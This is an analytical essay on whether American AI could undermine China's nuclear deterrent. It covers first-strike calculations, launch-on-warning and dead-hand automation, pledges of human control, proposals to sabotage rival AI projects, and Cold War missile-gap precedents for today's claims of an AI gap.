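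Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). UDN describes this as a hypothetical scenario in which Washington has built AI and other technologies into its decision systems, and nobody has measured such a speed in a real system.

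A faster decision would add little to a planned surprise attack, because a president could take weeks to prepare one. It would matter more against mobile launchers, though the attacker would still have to find them first. In the earlier example, a launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction and one warhead destroys anything within 5 km. If the decision takes 15 minutes and the missile flies for ten, the launcher has 25 minutes to escape and the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover the area. If the decision takes 90 seconds, six warheads might be enough.

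La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a French-language news site, points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate China's missiles, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Some of the studies also contain nearly the opposite warning. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and mislead China's own commanders.

Published studies are limited evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Fiona Cunningham, who has interviewed many Chinese strategists, says in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that armed forces have to teach and inform their own people, so outsiders can learn a good deal from their publications. But she says outsiders cannot learn from them what is in China's war plans or what its leaders were thinking. Researchers may also exaggerate American progress to win funding, or write partly for American readers.

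A RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found other priorities in more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected to the Chinese military. The main interests it reports are logistics and faster "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and hitting it. It also found growing concern that integrating AI would create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The survival of nuclear missiles is not among its headline findings.

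Sources beyond the studies that Buckley read also report this fear. SIPRI (2026) reports that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and lead to nuclear use, even as China pursues similar capabilities. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes Chinese concern that AI-enabled cyberattacks could find flaws in nuclear infrastructure. Many Chinese specialists therefore probably take the danger seriously. It is much less certain that Xi Jinping shares their view, though he chaired a meeting on military uses of AI in July.

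### When a first strike looks worthwhile

A government's estimate of its chance of success has a very large effect on whether a first strike looks worthwhile. Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a formula for this:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

A first strike has probability π of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, in which case the attacker gains a prize *V*. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers damage *D* from retaliation. Mounting the strike uses resources worth *I* either way, so the attacker's expected gain is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. Waiting is worth zero, so *V*\*, the smallest prize that would make a strike worth launching, is the value of *V* at which this expected gain is zero.

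The table uses invented values of 10 for *I* and 1,000 for *D*.

| Chance that the first strike succeeds (π) | Smallest prize that justifies it (*V*\*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | 122 |
| 0.99 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 11 |

If a disarming strike has an even chance of success, the attacker's prize must be worth more than the whole cost of retaliation. At 99 per cent, a prize a fiftieth as large is enough. The prize needed falls sixfold between 90 and 99 per cent, the range in which governments would find it hardest to test their systems. An official who believed the chance was 99 per cent when it was 90 would underestimate the risk of failure tenfold.

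The formula assumes that governments are risk-neutral, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. Brodie would have rejected that assumption when the loss is a country's major cities. The formula also treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure.

The assumption that waiting is worth zero is reasonable in peacetime but not in a severe crisis. Suppose a government whose strike would have a 90 per cent chance of success thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will strike first and do damage of 1,000. Waiting is then worth −100, and the smallest prize that justifies attacking falls from 122 to 11. If the government puts the chance of a rival strike at 11 per cent, attacking looks worthwhile with no prize. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Either side may strike simply because it expects the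 other to, even if neither wants war.

Every probability in this calculation is a belief. The United States would act on its own estimate of π, and China would react to its guess about that estimate. Because China cannot disarm the United States, fear of a disarming strike is more likely to change how China builds, guards and launches its weapons than to lead it to attempt such a strike.

### What a frightened government might do

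The simplest response to this fear is to build more weapons. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the New York Times suggested that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. Zhang says Chinese leaders settled the scale of the build-up in 2015 and 2016, so AI probably did not start it, but AI could affect how many weapons they eventually build. Americans who see the extra warheads as a bid for superiority might then try harder to find them, which would confirm China's fear.

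China could also prepare to launch on warning, in which case fear can raise the danger even if American forces do not change. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, Chinese leaders might put the chance of an American attack on a given day at one in a million. An alarm would then have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis and reports about American AI persuade them that the daily chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm would have an even chance of being real.

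In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. An officer who expected a disarming strike might have believed the warning.

AI could make such mistakes more or less likely. Horowitz notes that programmers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones to learn from, and that an enemy might hack or deceive it. People also trust machines too readily. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when their training and other reliable indicators contradicted it. But software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think.

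A government that feared losing its leaders or communications in the first minutes of a war could let more people order a launch. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that even the United States might do this if AI-guided drones made it easier to assassinate a president. They also imagine more countries building "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures would make retaliation harder to stop but, Goldstein and Salib warn, would also greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

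Horowitz argues that the choice to automate depends largely on how confident a state already is in its second strike. A confident state gains little from automation and has good reason to avoid its errors, but one that expects to lose its weapons or leaders within minutes may accept an unreliable system because it is fast. He thinks this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and Horowitz expects highly vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation.

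The argument is plausible, but these examples support it only weakly. Russia has a large and varied arsenal, and Horowitz attributes its interest mainly to the weakness of its conventional forces. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour cannot show which explanation is right. China would be a better test, because its leaders' confidence in their second strike could change while the political system stayed the same.

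If Horowitz is right, American efforts to undermine China's deterrent could make Americans less safe even if they never led to a war. China might respond by automating its warning or launch systems, and the United States would be the likely target of any mistaken launch.

He also expects armed forces to trust a new AI system too much at first, too little after some failures, and about the right amount once they have experience with it. In the early period, both American and Chinese commanders might overestimate America's ability to find China's launchers. That would be worse than if only one side made the mistake, because the Americans would be more willing to attack and the Chinese, fearing an attack, would be quicker to fire.

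### Promises of human control

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is from the White House, and the official Chinese summary said much the same, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says the agreement took a year of difficult diplomacy. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) regards the Lima statement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

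The statement rules out the simplest danger, which is a computer deciding by itself to start a nuclear war, but it doesn't cover the information that reaches the person who decides. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. A president who had 90 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would still formally be in control, and arguably so would a leader who had ordered a dead-hand system in advance.

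The New York Times found that there had been no formal talks on AI and nuclear decisions since Lima, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* and UDN. UDN adds that the three presidents did not discuss the subject at their summit in Shenzhen.

The day after that summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This broader understanding would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They have not said which operations are "major", or whether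 a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

Compliance would be hard to verify even if the terms were clearer. An inspector can count missile silos, but a government could change its launch software after the inspector left. Horowitz therefore favours more modest measures, such as an agreement to share information about autonomous systems and accidents, modelled on the one that the American and Soviet navies used to manage incidents at sea. He also recognises that states with insecure second-strike forces may refuse to give up automatic launch. A ban on it might then not cover the governments most likely to build dangerous systems.

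### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A government that feared losing its deterrent could instead try to stop its rival from building the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference in the training of a model, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. Each government would expect this response and so would not try to race ahead.

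Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that something like this already exists, because large data centres are vulnerable and states would not quietly accept a rival's superintelligence. To make it safer, they wanted governments to agree on which actions count as escalation, put data centres far from cities and let each other see more of their projects.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. The saboteur must therefore judge when the project has become too dangerous. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford similarly objected that governments can observe a rival's progress in AI far less well than a missile launch, and cannot be sure that sabotage would stop that progress.

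This problem is worse if AI develops as Horowitz describes. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he questions whether AGI will arrive all at once and cause a jump in military power. Capabilities may keep growing, and armed forces may take years to adopt them. If so, China would have no obvious event to show it when to attack. It might attack early and start a war over a project that posed little threat, or wait until the developer had stored copies of the model elsewhere, which the attack would miss.

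Even so, the proposal has one advantage over launch on warning. Covert sabotage can delay a project for months without killing anyone, whereas a government that waits for missiles to appear on radar has only minutes to decide whether to launch its own. The weakest part of the proposal is the threat to bomb data centres. An American president would probably treat a Chinese missile attack on Texas as an act of war, whatever the target, and China would have to expect that response. The threat would be believable only if Chinese leaders were convinced that losing the AI race meant losing their ability to retaliate.

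### Submission or a dangerous passage

Power transition theory's five-stage model predicts no major war when one state is much stronger than the other, because the weaker state cannot win and gives way. If AI made American nuclear primacy possible, the result might therefore be peace, though on American terms.

Goldstein and Salib are more pessimistic. They argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". It might win more proxy wars, but it could not safely invade a nuclear rival. If AGI does threaten deterrence, they expect the countries at risk to take extreme measures to save it, which they consider a grave danger whichever country is ahead. A state that disarmed its rivals could demand tribute or annex territory, so the peace that followed might be harsh.

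The two views are compatible to some extent, because power transition theory describes relations once preponderance exists, while Goldstein and Salib mostly address how a state would get there. The disagreement depends on how dangerous the move to primacy is and how long primacy lasts, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of major war is 0.5 per cent a year under mutual vulnerability and 0.1 per cent under primacy, and that the move takes four years. If the risk during the move is 5 per cent a year, it adds about 18 percentage points of risk, and primacy would have to last about 45 years to make up for it. If the risk is only 1 per cent a year, five years of primacy would be enough, though an advantage based on software might not last even five years.

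The period before a disarming strike becomes possible would not necessarily be dangerous. In Kroenig and Trager's model, both sides avoid conventional war when they expect it to turn nuclear, so growing Chinese vulnerability could make both more cautious. China might also have too little warning to react. But Chinese leaders who expected to lose their deterrent could decide that their position over Taiwan would only get worse, and that they should act while they could still retaliate.

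Fear of being second could also make both countries race. In Tan's model of the AGI race, a failed AI harms both countries equally. If a government expects its rival to go ahead anyway, the size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect its choice between leading and following. If the loser gets nothing, a project that costs 10 and has an even chance of staying under control is worth rushing for a prize of only 20, compared with 1,020 in the nuclear example with the same odds. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the countries choose it before the race begins and the expected disaster is bad enough.

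The result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If Goldstein and Salib are right that nuclear deterrence could protect the loser's territory, the state that comes second would suffer a serious setback but survive. In Tan's formula, if the loser keeps 40 per cent of the prize, the prize must be 100 rather than 20 to justify rushing. A secure second-strike capability would therefore reduce the pressure both to race and to attack.

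The early nuclear age only partly supports the idea that one state's dominance keeps the peace by making its rivals submit. The United States and the Soviet Union fought no major war while the United States was far ahead, but the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin and China still intervened in Korea. AI might give the United States a more complete advantage than it had then, but Chinese leaders would give way only if they believed in it, and Washington could not easily prove it without helping China hide its weapons better.

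## The missile gap and the window of vulnerability as precedents for claims of an AI gap

Chinese leaders who fear American AI have to guess what it can do. American leaders had to guess about Soviet missiles during the Cold War, and twice badly overestimated them. In the late 1950s many feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more long-range missiles than the United States. From about 1976 they feared a "window of vulnerability", a period of several years in which Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Some Americans now describe China's progress in AI in much the same way.

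### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). That autumn it put the first two satellites, Sputnik I and II, into orbit. A rocket that could launch a satellite could probably also carry a warhead to the United States.

In November a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither report. He had wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The panel warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it called for many more missiles and a costly programme of fallout shelters. Newspapers soon published the report's main points. Paul Nitze, a former State Department official who would lead a second alarm twenty years later, helped write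 the report.

The intelligence agencies could detect Soviet test launches, but they knew almost nothing about how many missiles were ready for use. In late 1957 the CIA expected about 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the agencies' estimate of early 1960 with the numbers that analysts later established.

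| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The agencies saw the Soviet Union testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model, because the SS-6 was huge, needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that crews could not store in it for long. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, contributed to the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact.

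By early 1960 the lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force was hard to explain. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no sign of them. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. This baffled the CIA, but the Air Force took it to mean that American spying was missing the evidence. That interpretation treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, so no search could disprove the forecast.

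Officials also disagreed about what they were forecasting. Until January 1960 the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, which people compared with the number the United States planned to build. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates then switched to estimates of how many the Soviet Union would probably build. At a hostile Senate hearing, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed the basis of its estimates.

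John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. Officials had briefed him, and he preferred the Air Force's higher estimates. But the CIA's own estimates were also far too high, so he did not have to invent a gap.

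Better evidence arrived quickly. In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory. From April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written that May, cut the estimate for mid-1961 from 150 Soviet launchers to between 50 and 100, and added that a strict reading of the evidence could put the number below 50.

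In the summer of 1961, satellite photographs showed two Soviet ICBM complexes. The US intelligence agencies' September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Once they had seen some of the sites, the agencies could forecast fairly well. They predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

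Claims of a missile gap gave the Air Force an argument for more missiles, the Democrats an election issue and Khrushchev, for a few years, a reputation for strength. Early in 1961, before estimates of Soviet missile numbers had fallen far, Kennedy sped up production of Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles. The United States ended up with 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It would have built many of them anyway, because both programmes had begun under Eisenhower.

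Khrushchev was worse off once Washington knew how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and in October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead. The Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States from Soviet territory. Many historians think Khrushchev sent such missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the shortage of ICBMs. If so, the bluff behind the missile gap contributed to the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

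### The window of vulnerability, 1976–1983

By the mid-1970s the United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, so Americans argued mainly about what the missiles in them could do. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads. According to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), by 1983 the Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 ICBMs with over 5,000 warheads, while the United States had 1,047 with about 2,150. The Soviet Union could aim two warheads at every American silo and still have more than half of its ICBM warheads left.

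*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reconstructs how Nitze thought a Soviet attack might unfold. The Soviet Union destroys the American silos but spares most cities. The president can then either surrender or use submarines and bombers against Soviet cities, whose people have already left or taken shelter, and lose the American cities in return. Nitze thought the attack very unlikely, but he worried that Soviet leaders would take more risks elsewhere because they knew that an American president would foresee this choice and back down.

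In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders known as Team B, which included Nitze, reassess the intelligence on Soviet forces. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the members were chosen for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat and that twelve weeks was too little time. Team B complained that the CIA relied too heavily on satellites and other technical sources and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It believed that those leaders expected to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

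Team B described Soviet programmes but did not try to compare them with American forces, so its report could not show that the Soviet Union had a usable advantage, although people often cited it as if it had. A Senate committee later judged, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, that Team B had made some valid criticisms but represented only one segment of opinion.

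The danger to the silos had a real technical basis, since Soviet warheads were becoming more numerous and more accurate. But Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War suggest that the danger was smaller than American officials believed. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of a senior Soviet defence official to compare American estimates with Soviet flight tests.

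Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads land. American intelligence put this at 220 to 280 metres for the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s. Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres. If *C* is that radius and *R* is the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²)

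American analysts expected that by the mid-1980s two Soviet warheads per silo would destroy about 90 per cent of American missile silos. If every warhead arrives and half land within 250 metres of their targets, that result implies that a warhead can destroy a silo from about 320 metres away. If the true accuracy is 375 metres instead of 250, each warhead's chance of success falls from 68 to 40 per cent, and two warheads per silo destroy only 64 per cent of the silos. About 360 of 1,000 American missiles would then survive, instead of 100. In Podvig's own calculation, which also accounts for the missiles actually deployed, the Soviet Union barely reached the feared capability in 1991.

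Podvig also argues that the Soviet programme was meant mainly to ensure that the country could retaliate. The Soviet Union spent heavily on mobile launchers and on missiles that could survive a nearby nuclear explosion, and it abandoned a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. This is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not mainly preparing a first strike, although stronger silos and better command systems would also have helped it to fight a nuclear war.

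Even if the American estimates had been right, the Soviet Union would not have been safe from retaliation. In 1983 American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads. If half had been in port and lost, about 2,500 would have remained, not counting those on bombers. Nitze argued that a president would not dare to use them. He cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation after a Soviet first strike would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. That figure depended on very effective Soviet civil defence, and it would still have meant about 12 million deaths.

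President Reagan appointed the commission in January 1983, under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, to decide what to do about the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that was accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. Nitze had supported moving missiles among thousands of shelters so that the Soviet Union could not tell which were occupied, but earlier plans to do this were expensive and unpopular. The Scowcroft Commission agreed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos, but denied that this was decisive.

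Part of its reasoning was about timing. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases well before missiles from the Soviet Union could reach the ICBM silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the bases would be hit first, and the president could fire the ICBMs before their silos were hit. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, most of the bombers on alert would have time to take off. American forces therefore had to be "assessed collectively and not in isolation", according to excerpts that the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprinted.

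The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, and Reagan endorsed this in April 1983, according to the Office of the Historian. The MX had been meant to solve the vulnerability of those silos, but the commission had other reasons for wanting it. It thought that the United States should also be able to threaten Soviet silos and command bunkers, and that it would be unstable for only one side to have this ability. It also wanted both countries to move over time towards missiles with fewer warheads, because these make less tempting targets.

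Podvig traces the MX, the more accurate Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative to the American alarm. Some of these weapons probably made Soviet leaders feel less secure. American analysts worried that vulnerable silos would tempt Moscow to attack. But former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War said that their high command had noticed how poorly protected the American silos were and concluded that the missiles in them must be meant for a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

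### Claims of an AI gap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models on several reasoning tests. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call. In July the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which compared the contest with China to the space race.

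People who warn of an AI gap mostly say that the American lead is shrinking, not that China is already ahead, which is a more modest claim than Kennedy's. But the stronger warnings depend on the same three steps as the two Cold War alarms.

| Step | Missile gap | Window of vulnerability | AI gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that the rival does as much as it could | The Soviet Union deploys hundreds of its first ICBM | Soviet warheads are accurate enough to destroy nearly every silo | China overtakes the best American models within a few years |
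| Treat one part of the balance as the whole | ICBMs, without bombers | Silos, without submarines and bombers | Test scores, without chips, armed forces or nuclear weapons |
| Predict that the rival will exploit its lead | Surprise attack | Nuclear blackmail | Military dominance for whoever wins the race |

The reaction to DeepSeek included a false comparison similar to the earlier one between possible Soviet missiles and planned American ones. Many reports said that the company had built its model for less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model and left out research, failed experiments and chip purchases, but commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American companies.

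The size of the gap also depends on which part of AI is being compared. In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Someone who wanted to raise more alarm could point to electricity, since China generates much more of it than the United States.

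As in 1960, some of the people who describe the gap have a stake in how large it appears. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China could win the AI race and has also argued that his company should be free to sell chips there. Others cite the same danger as a reason to stop those sales. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a good reason to look for measurements from people with less to gain.

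### What the measured gaps leave out

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four months behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. This means that open-weight models could do roughly what the leading closed models could do four months earlier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

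Both figures are much better evidence than the 1960 estimates, because the testers could run the models themselves. They support the view that China is close behind in the models people can use. But Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. American companies also release open models, and a Chinese company could keep its best one private. The British figure does cover Chinese models, but only two of them on one kind of task.

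Neither organisation could test a model that a company had not released or shared. Leading American companies often have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell, so the true gap may be wider. A government could also have a secret model for military use. Developers can train their models to do well on familiar tests, which would make a gap look narrower than it is.

A state's military power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, how good its sensors and weapons are, and how quickly its armed forces adopt new software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies finish a model six months before Chinese companies finish an equivalent one, but the American military needs 30 months to put it to use and the Chinese military needs 18. China would then have its model in service six months before the United States. If both militaries needed 30 months,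 the United States would keep its six-month lead.

Even if one side had a real military lead, we could not infer from it whether either side could escape retaliation. A model that finds flaws in ordinary software four months earlier than its rival may not help locate a missile submarine. Treating a lead on cyber tests as a threat to China's nuclear forces would repeat the mistake of treating silos as the whole American deterrent. Neither organisation measured how many launchers an attacker could destroy.

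### When the alarm is justified

The history of the arms race also includes serious underestimates. American intelligence thought in 1949 that the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb until 1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet missile deployments for much longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, and that the belief in constant exaggeration was a myth. A former special assistant to Eisenhower argued in The New York Review of Books that predictions of the Soviet threat had been consistently exaggerated. Neither can be right about the whole period, because American estimates erred in both directions.

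Some of the predicted growth also happened later. A subsequent American estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in service by October 1963 at 105 to 120, or about 220 including those under construction. The missile gap was real by 1970, about a decade after Kennedy warned of it, when the Soviet Union had more than 1,250 launchers and the United States had about 1,050.

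The Soviet Union did not attack after it pulled ahead, which is evidence against the third step in the argument. Nitze would have answered that it became bolder in other ways, and he saw the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as proof. But the Soviet Union was trying to save a friendly government on its border, and it had invaded Hungary in 1956, when it was far behind. The invasion of Afghanistan is therefore weak evidence that missile numbers made Soviet leaders bolder.

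AI could change faster than missile forces did. In 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least 18 months to build a launch site, which gave satellites ample time to find it. A company can improve a model in weeks and copy it in hours. A given lag can also leave a model further behind when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a model seven months behind would manage tasks only about 30 per cent as long as the leader's. If it doubled once a year, the figure would be about 67 per cent.

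Secret progress would also be harder to detect, because satellites cannot show which model is running inside a data centre. Analysts who found no sign of a Chinese military breakthrough would have less reason to be reassured than the CIA had in 1960, when a large missile force should have left visible traces. The Air Force was wrong to argue that evidence of such a force was hidden, but evidence of an advance in software could be.

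A government that cannot tell whether a gap is real can still choose responses that make sense either way. Polaris submarines made American retaliation more secure whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or four hundred. Putting MX missiles in old silos was a poorer choice, because it gave the Soviet Union a valuable target and a new reason to fear a first strike. For AI, protecting command networks and guarding models against theft would be worthwhile whether or not China is about to catch up. A crash programme to find China's missile launchers would be much riskier if the fear behind it were false, since it could push China towards launching on warning without making the United States any safer.
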